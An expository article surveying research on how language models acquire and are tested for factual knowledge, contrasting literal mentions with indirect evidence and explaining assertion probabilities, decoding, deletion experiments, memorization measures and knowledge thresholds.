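# Literal and indirect evidence in how language models learn facts, and what it means for a model to know one

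## How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses those probabilities to write new text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can state facts, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers often write such a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object: (France, capital, Paris). The model learns these facts from passages that state them or from other passages that make it possible to infer them, without anyone entering the triplets by hand.

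Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, asked on the discussion forum LessWrong how many times a fact must appear in the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, before the model knows it. He had heard that GPT-3 knew the names of most prominent members of the forum's community, and he wondered whether it had seen each name ten times or ten thousand. Ten thousand seemed too many to him, even in a training set of about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To get a rough estimate, he asked GPT-3 "Who is X?" for a series of names and searched the web for each. Many of the names returned about ten thousand hits, and since GPT-3 had trained on only a fraction of the web, he guessed that its training data mentioned each of these names a hundred or a thousand times.

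The guess depends on what counts as a mention. Search hits include every page with the name on it, even pages without any information about what the person does. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) counted documents, so a string repeated many times on one web page counted once. They also counted each page once even though GPT-2, the model they studied, had trained on it about twelve times.

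It also depends on what counts as knowing. Kokotajlo accepted answers that came close. GPT-3 described him as a filmmaker, which is true of a better-known man with the same name. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, counts a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one question that links the subject to the answer. But a model can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later on. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats accuracy as a function of how many times the model has encountered the fact, instead of looking for a single moment of learning.

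A model may also reach a correct answer by inference. GPT-3 placed one member of the community at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with ties to the forum, and Kokotajlo counted this as close enough. A model could infer that answer from the words that usually appear near the man's name, even if no page said where he works. Another user tried an Estonian politician, whom GPT-3 described as a software developer from Estonia. GPT-3 may have inferred the country from the name alone.

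### Training by prediction

Before training, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000 entries. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, give the example of "preposterous", which may become three tokens: "prepo", "ster" and "ous". At each position in the text the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes a little more probable. For a text of n tokens, the quantity that training reduces (the loss) is

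loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first.

Suppose the text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". At the last word, the adjustment makes "Florence" more probable after "Dante was born in". It also tends to make city names in general more probable after "was born in". The formula does not separate these two effects. *Facts in Stats* (2025) starts from the observation that one simple objective teaches a model both the patterns of language and a large amount of knowledge about the world.

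A language model usually learns little from a single encounter with a fact. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data of an open model, OLMo. The probability the model assigned to the phrases they tested rose after each passage, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model learns a fact gradually over repeated encounters and partly forgets it between them.

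*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical lower bound on a newly trained model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Carlini and colleagues recovered strings from GPT-2 that appeared in only one training document, but this doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns an average over many facts. They searched for extreme cases, in data the model had been trained on a dozen times.

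### The probability of an answer

Many answers are longer than one token. The model's probability for the whole answer is the probability of the first token given the prompt (the text that the user supplies), times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on.

A fact's assertion probability is the probability that a model produces the correct answer to a prompt that asks for the fact. For example, suppose an invented composer, Ilse Varro, was born in San Marino, and the prompt is "The composer Ilse Varro was born in". If the model gives "San" a probability of 0.30 as the next token and gives "Marino" a probability of 0.20 after "San", the fact's assertion probability is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

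Researchers mostly report the logarithm of this probability, because products of many small numbers soon become unwieldy, while logarithms can be added. Here, −1.20 and −1.61 add up to −2.81. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and with natural logarithms each drop of 0.69 halves the probability.

### From probabilities to an answer

The software that runs a language model can use the model's token probabilities to choose an answer in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose the two most probable first tokens are "San" (0.30) and "Paris" (0.25), and the most probable token after "San" is "Francisco" (0.50). Greedy decoding then produces "San Francisco", which has a total probability of 0.15. "Paris" was the more probable answer at 0.25, but greedy decoding ruled it out at the first step because "San" was the more probable token.

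Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "San Marino" would come up about six times in a hundred. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before the rescaling, which raises the odds of "San" over "Paris" from 1.2 to 1.44. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable.

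A tester who reads one greedy answer would therefore conclude that the model does not know where Varro was born, even though the same weights would produce the right answer a handful of times in a hundred samples.

A language model can fail every question about a fact it was taught and still give a sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it did before training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained twenty invented facts one after another into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tested it on the earlier ones. In the runs that taught each fact by repeating a single statement, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In those cases, the log probability of a sentence stating the fact had kept a median of 69% of the rise that training had given it. Most of the wrong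 answers contained material from a fact taught later. The evidence is indirect because it rests on one sentence per fact, and the paper does not show that the lost answers could still be recovered from the model.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can also state a fact because the prompt contains it. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the fact is gone when the next conversation begins. The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, as when a user writes "The capital of France is London" (an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026)) and then asks for the capital. Either source can determine the answer. Augenstein's *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) notes that models often ignore a prompt that conflicts with what they learned in training, while *Memory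 vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which coherent evidence in the prompt had a strong influence. Kokotajlo's question concerns only the weights, so any test of it has to keep the fact out of the prompt.

What a model can do with a fact depends heavily on how it received the fact. O'Neill and colleagues tested models on invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the facts and 91% with the relevant fact in the prompt, under a lenient grading that accepted any answer containing the fact. A stricter grading required the answer to the question itself, for example that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if someone filled it with liquid nitrogen. Models trained on one statement repeated in two formats scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on the strict grading than on the lenient one, because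 they could often recite the fact but not apply it. Training on 24 varied examples of the same fact cut the difference to 3 or 4 points. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also found, across several synthetic datasets, that models generalise better from facts in the prompt than from training on them. For example, a model trained on "B's mother is A" may be unable to answer "Who is A's son?"

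### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Facts can enter the weights at different stages of training. Pretraining trains a model with no knowledge on a vast, varied collection of text, where possible without repeating any of it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of good answers to users' requests.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a recent open family of models, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion tokens, less than 1% as many, in the final stages that turn the model into an assistant. Another 150 billion tokens were used between pretraining and these final stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 100 billion of these make up a "midtraining" stage, with text selected to improve particular abilities such as mathematics.

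Most experimenters who want to plant a fact use fine-tuning, because pretraining a model from scratch is very expensive. But in fine-tuning, the new fact may be almost the only thing the model trains on for a while, whereas in pretraining it is mixed with everything else in the corpus. The number of mentions needed in fine-tuning therefore can't be assumed to apply to pretraining. Instead of fine-tuning or starting from scratch, Chang and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo from saved intermediate versions and replaced a small part of the ordinary data with their fictional passages once every 100 steps.

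### From blanks to questions

In the first large test of factual knowledge in language models, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". A test sentence or question like this is called a probe. The test accepted only single-token answers, because longer ones would have required decoding choices that obscure what the model knows.

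The fill-in-the-blank format suited the models of the time. BERT, the strongest in the comparison, had trained by filling in randomly hidden words, and it could use the text on both sides of a gap. GPT-3 and its successors predict only the next token, so a fill-in-the-blank test can understate what they recall, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out. Later tests have mostly used questions instead. Blanks are easy to convert into questions. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), for example, turned "X was born in ___" into "Where was X born?" to test a question-answering system on the same facts.

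The definition allows no partial knowledge. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or about 17% each if the logarithms are natural. Rome ranked first, but the correct answer is Florence, so by this definition BERT did not know the fact.

Petroni and colleagues also compared BERT with a baseline that ignored the subject and always named the most common object for the relation. On some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, the larger BERT model ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, while the baseline scored 22.0%. For relations that pair each subject with its own object, such as countries and their capitals, BERT scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. For relations in which many subjects share many objects, BERT scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%, so a correct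 answer there is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about the subject.

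## Literal mentions and indirect evidence

A literal mention of a fact is a passage in the training text that states the fact, in any wording. Indirect evidence is training text that entails the fact or makes it more likely without stating it. For the invented composer Ilse Varro, "Ilse Varro was born in San Marino" is a literal mention of her birthplace. "Ilse Varro went to primary school in San Marino" is indirect evidence for it, because most children go to school in the country where they were born.

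A passage contains a literal mention of a fact if some part of it means the same as the fact, so that each follows from the other given only the meanings of the words. The rest of the passage can be about something else, and the statement doesn't have to be true. O'Neill and colleagues made up the fact that Zorvathine melts when cooled, and every training sentence that stated it was a literal mention.

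Indirect evidence has an exact definition in terms of probability. Let F be the fact, E the text, and K everything the reader already knows. The text supports the fact if

P(F | E, K) > P(F | K)

that is, if the fact is more probable given the text than without it. If the left side equals 1, the text entails the fact, given K. A literal mention from a trustworthy source also satisfies the inequality, so the definition of indirect evidence has to exclude passages that state the fact.

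These are the probabilities a careful reader should assign. Training a particular model on text that entails the fact may not change the probability that the model asserts the fact at all.

### What one sentence supports

One user who replied to Kokotajlo's question on LessWrong wanted to know how much training on a statement changes the probability a model gives to related statements it hasn't read. For example, if the training text contained the invented sentence "Ixlthubs live in the water", would that change the probability of "Ixlthubs live in the Pacific" or "Ixlthubs cannot survive on land"? The user was drafting a proposal to insert invented facts throughout the training data of BigScience, an open research project that was building a language model.

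The sentence entails neither claim, since there is plenty of water outside the Pacific, and frogs and crabs can survive on land. But it supports both. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 kinds of animal live in water, that 24 of these 30 cannot survive on land and 6 live in the Pacific, and that neither claim is true of the other 70. A reader who knows only that ixlthubs are animals should think there is a 24% chance that they cannot survive on land and a 6% chance that they live in the Pacific. After reading that they live in the water, the reader should raise these to 24/30 = 80% and 6/30 = 20%. Both probabilities rise by the same factor, 100/30, but the reader should now believe that ixlthubs cannot survive on land and still doubt that they live in the Pacific.

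A language model could also raise the probability of "Ixlthubs cannot survive on land" merely because "water" and "land" often appear in the same texts. This association would make "Ixlthubs can survive on land" more probable too, so a tester has to compare the probabilities of the two sentences.

### From repetition to guesswork

Several cases fall between a word-for-word statement and a guess. The table shows them for the fact that Ilse Varro was born in San Marino.

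| Type of evidence | Example | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "Ilse Varro was born in San Marino." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "Ilse Varro is a native of San Marino." | Nothing beyond the meaning of "native" |
| Another name or description | "The composer of *Night Ferry* was born in San Marino." | Varro composed *Night Ferry* |
| One statement plus general knowledge | "Ilse Varro was born in Borgo Maggiore." | Borgo Maggiore is a town in San Marino |
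| Statements in separate documents | "Ilse Varro was born in the same village as Aldo Renzi." "Aldo Renzi was born in San Marino." | The connection between the two |
| Statistical support | "Ilse Varro went to primary school in San Marino." | Most children go to school in their country of birth |
| Guess from the name | No text about Varro | "Varro" looks Italian, and Italy surrounds San Marino |

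Verbatim repetitions and paraphrases are literal mentions. Descriptions such as "the composer of *Night Ferry*" or "the 47th president" are harder to classify because they don't name the person, but the rest of the document usually does. A news article may name Donald Trump in its first line and call him "the 47th president" in its third, and an encyclopedia article about Varro will mostly call her "she". The passage counts as a literal mention if the document identifies the person, and as indirect evidence if the reader needs a second document to find out who it is. "The president" is harder still to classify because it refers to different people in texts from different years.

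A reader can infer the fact from the sentence about Borgo Maggiore only if they know where the town is, so the sentence can be evidence only for a model that already knows the town's location.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a larger example of evidence in separate documents. The researchers fine-tuned language models on about 5,000 short documents for each of several disguised cities. Each document gave a distance or direction between a known city and a disguised one, such as "City 50337". A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Distances from a few more cities add circles that all meet only at Paris. The researchers added some noise to the distances, so the documents make Paris overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. No single document identifies the city, but the fine-tuned model could name it with none of the distances in the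 prompt. Drawing a conclusion in this way, from statements seen in training that are not in the prompt, is called out-of-context inference.

In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, each document recorded flips of a biased coin. Several hundred flips are strong evidence that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, even though any single flip is almost no evidence. Statistical support for a fact can likewise come from many passages that each provide very little evidence alone.

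A model can guess from the name without having read anything about Varro, as long as it has read about other people with similar names. Such guesses contribute to the fact's baseline, which is the probability that the model would answer correctly without any evidence specific to the fact. GPT-3's answer about the Estonian politician may have been partly such a guess.

### Direct and indirect evidence in language learning

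Linguists draw a similar distinction when they study how children learn grammar. *The role of indirect positive evidence in syntactic acquisition* (Pearl and Mis, 2016) classifies a child's evidence in two ways. Evidence is positive if it concerns what occurs in the language, and negative if it concerns what is absent from it. It is direct if it leaves no doubt about whether a sentence is grammatical, and indirect if the child has to infer this.

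Their example is the word "one". The sentence "Jack already has a red cup but he wants another one" gives a child direct positive evidence about the word. "Jack has a red cup and Lily wants it" gives indirect positive evidence, because a child can learn from "it" how pronouns refer back to earlier words and apply that to "one". An adult who corrects the child's use of "one" provides direct negative evidence. A child who notices that nobody says "the one of the bowl" has indirect negative evidence.

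The inference from "it" to "one" relies on a more general hypothesis, that both words follow the same rule. The child learns the rule from sentences with "it", and the rule then predicts how "one" behaves. Inferences about facts can work the same way. Suppose a model has read many biographies of pupils at a certain music school, nearly all of them born in San Marino. A passage that mentions Varro as a pupil there is then evidence that she was born in San Marino.

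The parallel is limited, because a literal mention states the fact itself, while direct evidence about grammar is an example of correct usage. Nobody explains the rule for "one" to a toddler, for instance.

How much a learner can infer from indirect evidence also depends on what it already knows. *Indirect Evidence and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2009) describes a statistical model that learned how "one" is used from indirect evidence in realistic input, without a grammatical constraint that linguists had assumed was necessary and many thought was innate. But the researchers gave the model other knowledge of language at the start, so part of the problem became explaining how a child would learn that knowledge.

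Pearl and Mis simulated a learner that used indirect positive evidence from other pronouns, and it reproduced the looking behaviour of eighteen-month-olds in an earlier experiment. However, the learner used a non-adult rule that interpreted "one" differently depending on the context. A correct response can come from knowledge that would fail elsewhere, so a language model's correct answer to a single question also calls for caution.

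Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, applied the distinction to language models. They added sentences containing invented words to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small model on the result. One test measured whether the model preferred "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" when the subject was an invented word. The direct evidence was the correct test sentence itself. Lexically indirect evidence had the same structure but different words ("is painting herself"), and syntactically indirect evidence had a different structure ("judges her work"). The researchers made each invented word a single new token because parts of familiar words could have given the model clues.

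The model learned from training sentences identical to the test sentence, although the number it needed varied across the seven grammatical patterns studied. For some patterns, it failed to learn from as many as 100 training sentences with the same structure as the test sentence but different words. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped. The training text contained only about 16 million words, so the result is weak evidence about large models, and it concerns grammar rather than facts. Still, it suggests that evidence that looks almost direct to a person can be of little use to a model.

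Some papers use the term "indirect evidence" differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, gave models evidence in the prompt that contradicted their earlier answers. For the claim that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes, their "direct evidence" was a paraphrase, and a program checked that the paraphrase and the claim entailed each other. Their "indirect evidence" stated the same number of episodes and added details such as the title of the first one. Both would be literal mentions if they appeared in training text, since extra details don't stop a passage from stating a fact. Still, several paraphrases persuaded the models more often than repeating one statement or adding details did.

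### Reversals, tables, denials and fiction

Whether "A is B" also means that B is A depends on the kind of sentence. "The composer of *Night Ferry* is Ilse Varro" means the same in either order, because both expressions refer to one person, but "Florence is a city" can't be reversed. "B's mother is A" means the same as "A is B's mother", but to conclude from it that A has a son, we also need to know that B is male.

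By this definition, a reversed statement is a literal mention if its meaning stays the same, so anyone removing a fact from the training data should delete the statements in both directions. But a model trained on one direction may still fail questions in the other, so a study of how many mentions a model needs to answer a particular question should count the two directions separately.

A table row such as "Varro, Ilse; composer; San Marino" states Ilse Varro's birthplace if the last column has the heading "Place of birth". If the software that prepares the training text removes the heading, the row is only indirect evidence of her birthplace, because it links her to San Marino without specifying whether she was born, lived or died there.

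There is some evidence that models do memorize tables. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a model's ability to predict a document depended on having trained on that document. Tables, television listings and car advertisements were among the documents with high scores. But the researchers tested whether the models could predict a table's text, not whether they could answer questions about the table. The documents with the highest scores also tended to have less effect on the models' predictions of other texts. The researchers suspected that many of these documents were low-quality text with little information useful elsewhere.

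"Ilse Varro was not born in San Marino" contains every word of a literal mention but states the opposite. It is direct negative evidence, in the terms that Pearl and Mis use for grammar. A search for documents that contain both "Varro" and "San Marino" would still count it as a mention. Training on the sentence makes "San Marino" more probable after "Ilse Varro was not born in", and some of this increase could carry over to "Ilse Varro was born in". If so, training on the denial would make the model more likely to say that Varro was born in San Marino. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens, and how strongly.

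Fiction can be presented as fact or labeled as fiction. Chang and colleagues' passages about fictional entities read like ordinary factual text, so they were literal mentions of invented facts. The sentence "In the novel, the composer Ilse Varro is born in San Marino" states a fact about the novel. It would be a literal mention of her birthplace only without the words "in the novel". Text can lose this kind of label when it is prepared for training, because a sentence can be separated from the title page that identifies it as fiction.

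### The removal test

The definitions so far sort passages by their meaning. The removal test instead identifies which passages a model's knowledge depends on. Knowledge of a fact depends on literal mentions if a model trained without those passages no longer produces the fact.

Let p be the assertion probability of a fact after training on all the data, q the assertion probability after training on the same data without the literal mentions, and b the baseline. Then

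p − q = the part that depends on the literal mentions
q − b = the part that remains because of indirect evidence

Suppose p is 0.60, q is 0.15 and b is 0.01. The literal mentions account for 0.45 of the total rise of 0.59, or 76%. On a logarithmic scale, they account for only about a third, because the indirect evidence multiplied the probability by 15 and the literal mentions multiplied it by a further 4. Both figures come from the same deletion, so "mostly learned from literal mentions" means little without a stated scale.

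The test can also miss literal mentions that could have taught the model the fact on their own. If the indirect evidence alone brings the probability to 0.58, deleting those mentions lowers it by only 0.02. To detect such mentions, an experimenter would also have to train a model with the literal mentions but without the indirect evidence.

*Connecting the Dots* considers a developer who tries to keep a model from learning a dangerous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, by removing every explicit statement of it from the training data. The model might still infer the fact from any remaining descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. In the removal test, q would then still be well above b after the developer deleted all the literal mentions.

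Zhang and colleagues gave the test a mathematical form for single documents. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in the document that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. The definition uses averages because training runs differ by chance, and the effect of one document is usually too small to detect by comparing two models. The researchers trained 400 models on each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the models trained on it with the models that were not.

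A document with many near-copies gets a low score, because a model that never saw the document itself has probably seen one of the others. With nine other copies, the chance of this is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to find rare information and ignore common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France". It also means that each mention of a well-known fact can have a score near zero even though the mentions together taught the model the fact, so an experimenter has to delete them as a group to measure their effect.

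### Choosing what to delete

Deleting a group of passages requires a rule for which ones belong to it. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of memorization pointed out that counterfactual memorization is low for each near-copy of a document, even though the model seems to have memorized something. One could respond by deleting every document that contains, say, a particular Bible quotation. But the rule can be made more abstract step by step, until it selects every document about frogs, including those without the word "frog". If the model then does badly on frogs, it has lost the material it generalised from, so the deletion would not count as a test of memorization.

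Likewise, a text search can find every copy of "Ilse Varro was born in San Marino", but finding the paraphrases takes some understanding of language, and finding "the composer of *Night Ferry*" takes knowledge of music. The person or program selecting the passages can find the two sentences about Varro and Aldo Renzi only by making the same inference that the model might make. If the rule extends to everything about San Marino, the model may fail because it no longer knows that the country exists.

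The commenter suggested measuring how much a model generalises by the complexity of the rule that selects which passages to delete. If a very simple rule selects the passages, and the model fails without them, it had memorised them. The more the rule has to generalise to find the passages, the more the model was generalising. The measure needs a limit on how much the rule may delete, since "delete every document that contains a common word" is a simple rule that would ruin any model.

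This proposal makes memorization a matter of degree, and Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, reaches a similar view through a different argument. He distinguishes verbatim memorization, such as knowing the first ten digits of pi, from reconstruction, in which someone remembers a few key words of a song and works out much of the rest from the rhymes and grammar. Memorization can also be semantic, as when a person learns the names of the bones in the body, which is content rather than a particular text. Even a short answer can be partly reconstructed. A model that has retained only "San" from Varro's birthplace, and can tell that the answer is a country, can work out "Marino".

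For texts, though, literal mentions and indirect evidence differ in kind. "Ilse Varro was born in San Marino" states the fact and "Ilse Varro was born in Borgo Maggiore" doesn't, whatever rule is used to delete passages. Descriptions and tables without headings are borderline cases, but most sentences are easy to classify. The removal test can't replace this classification. If the fact follows only from the two sentences about Varro and Renzi together, deleting either one makes the fact impossible to infer, yet neither is a literal mention.

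Models rely on both kinds of text to varying degrees, since training adjusts the same weights in the same way for both. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) distinguishes passages that entail a fact from passages that influence the model's prediction of it. The two groups overlapped more for larger models and for models trained on more text, which suggests that stronger models rely more on passages that entail the fact. Even in the largest model, many passages that didn't entail the fact had large effects on the prediction.

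For grammar, scale seems to widen the range of relevant passages. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of small models, reports that the most influential passages for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" included more related structures as scale increased. This needn't conflict with the result about facts, because a sentence can state a fact, while a model has to learn a grammatical pattern from examples. Interactions between examples played a considerable role even though the researchers had chosen patterns because they seemed likely to depend on specific examples. When a model can learn something only from a combination of passages, there is no single correct way to divide the influence among them.

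## What the probability of an assertion shows

A fact's assertion probability is a number between 0 and 1, but the usual question is whether the model knows the fact. To get a yes-or-no answer, a researcher chooses a threshold above which the model counts as knowing or believing the fact. Researchers use several thresholds, and a model can pass one and fail another on the same fact.

### Three cut-offs

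The most common test counts a fact as known if the correct answer is the model's most probable one. Petroni and colleagues defined knowledge this way, and tests that check a single greedily decoded answer approximate this definition. The result depends on how probable the other answers are, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.04 passes if every other answer has less, while one with 0.49 fails if a wrong answer has 0.51.

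A second option is to require a fixed probability, such as 0.5. This is stricter, since an answer with more than half the total probability is always the most probable one.

A much more lenient test counts a fact as known if the correct answer appears at least once in n samples. If a single sample is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

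P(correct at least once in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives 63%, so a model that answers wrongly 999 times in a thousand will pass more often than not.

The table applies the three cut-offs to the birthplace of Ilse Varro, an invented composer. The correct answer, San Marino, had an assertion probability of 0.06.

| Cut-off | Result for "San Marino" |
|---|---|
| Most probable answer | Fails, because "Paris" has 0.25 |
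| Fixed probability of 0.5 | Fails |
| At least once in 50 samples | Passes with a probability of 95% |

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used the third cut-off to study how often models reproduce their training text word for word. They turned the formula around to find how many samples a user needs for a chance q of seeing the text at least once:

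n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

In one example, they gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly, then chose a wrong token because the right one ranked second, and never returned to the original text. When they instead sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the full 50-token continuation had a probability of 16.2%. The formula gives a 90% chance of seeing it in 14 samples.

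The choice of cut-off made a large difference in a test on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, reproduced 1.3% of them with greedy decoding and up to 9.04% with enough samples. The cut-off can also change which of two models reproduces more emails. With greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but with sampling it reproduced fewer, however many samples the researchers allowed.

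With enough samples, a model could also produce a text by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Even when they required only a 10% chance of a match, the model reproduced practically none of these emails until it had more than 50,000 attempts at each. Luck can therefore explain very few of the matches with training emails.

Facts are much easier to guess than 50 tokens of an email. A model that picks a person's country of birth at random from 200 countries has a 0.5% chance of being right each time, and a 99% chance of naming the right country at least once in 1,000 samples. That cut-off would therefore count the model as knowing everyone's country of birth, even though it was guessing at random.

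### Grades of knowledge

A researcher can also combine several cut-offs into a scale. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used an early scale of this kind, with four grades. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, on questions made from Wikidata facts. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four other questions and their answers as examples. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5.

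| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown. The model correctly answered Punta Gorda after some prompts but answered Belmopan after others. A test with a single prompt would have classified this fact as known or unknown depending on which examples the prompt contained.

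The grades predicted the model's later accuracy. After Gekhman and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on a mix of other questions, it correctly answered 98% of the HighlyKnown questions, 68% of the MaybeKnown, 14% of the WeaklyKnown and 2% of the Unknown.

The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown depends on the sampling temperature, though. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with a probability of 0.05 after every prompt, and one wrong answer has the other 0.95. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer is almost certain to appear in 160 samples, which would make the fact WeaklyKnown. At 0.5, its probability falls to 0.0028 and it has only a 36% chance of appearing, so the fact would probably be Unknown.

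### Where the cut-offs go wrong

A model can divide its probability between several wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "the city of Paris" 0.15 and "London" 0.35. It fails a test that scores only the most probable wording, although it gives Paris 0.45 in total. A fairer test adds up the probabilities of each answer's wordings before comparing the answers. A person or a program has to judge which wordings mean the same thing, and the test has to add up the wordings of wrong answers too, since "the city of London" may also have some probability.

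Even when the probabilities of the different wordings are added together, Paris gets 0.45, which is below a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The remaining 0.20 might belong to replies that name no city, such as "That depends on the period". If the tester divides by the total for the cities alone, Paris gets 0.45/0.80 = 0.56 and passes. Whether the model counts as knowing the capital of France then depends on how the tester treats replies that don't answer the question.

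A high baseline causes a different error. For example, no training text mentions Tarmo Kuuselaid, an invented Estonian politician. A model that has read about many people with Estonian names might still give "Estonia" a probability of 0.6 when asked for his country of birth. The answer is correct and passes a cut-off of 0.5, but the model has learned nothing about Kuuselaid.

When the baseline is low, a fixed cut-off can miss most of what a model has learned. Suppose training raises the probability of a village as someone's birthplace from 0.00001 to 0.02. The probability is 2,000 times higher, and we can express this in bits, where each bit is one doubling:

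bits learned = log₂(0.02 / 0.00001) ≈ 11

Yet the model still gives some other answer 98% of the time. Reaching the cut-off of 0.5 would take only another 4.6 bits. The model has therefore covered about 70% of the distance from the baseline to the cut-off, in bits, but a test that uses this cut-off shows no progress.

The assertion probability itself matters to a user who wants to know how often the model will answer correctly, but a researcher who wants to know what the training text taught the model needs the change in that probability from the baseline.

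### Correcting for the baseline

*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called KaRR, which compares the probability of an answer with its probability when part of the question is missing. For a subject s, a relation r and an object o,

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

The first ratio shows how much more probable the object becomes when the prompt specifies the relation as well as the subject. The second shows how much the object's probability rises when the subject is added to a prompt that specifies only the relation. A model that names Vienna as the birthplace of every composer gets a second ratio of about 1, because the composer's name makes no difference. KaRR is the geometric mean of the two ratios, so a low value of either lowers it.

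KaRR corrects only partly for guesses from a name. Suppose the model has read about Varro and gives "San Marino" a probability of 0.06 when asked for her birthplace, 0.015 when the prompt contains only her name, and 0.0006 when asked for the birthplace of an unnamed person. The ratios are 4 and 100, so KaRR is √(4 × 100) = 20. If the three probabilities of "Estonia" for Kuuselaid are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.006, the ratios are the same and KaRR is again 20, although the model has only guessed from the name. This happens because the second ratio counts everything the name contributes as knowledge of the person.

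Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, combine a correction with a fixed cut-off. They are concerned with memorized text rather than facts. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common everywhere, even if the whole sentence is in the training data. Under their definition, a model has memorized a continuation s of a passage p only if

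P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

where m and n are cut-offs that the tester chooses, and P(s) is the average probability of the continuation after other passages drawn at random from the training data. The first condition requires that the model is likely to produce the text, and the second that this particular passage makes it likely.

In Llama and OPT, two families of open models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would label as memorized did not meet the new definition. Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual memorization and found a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages in a small model. This is reasonable support for a measure that needs no retraining, though a sample of 50 can't show how well it works in a model thousands of times larger.

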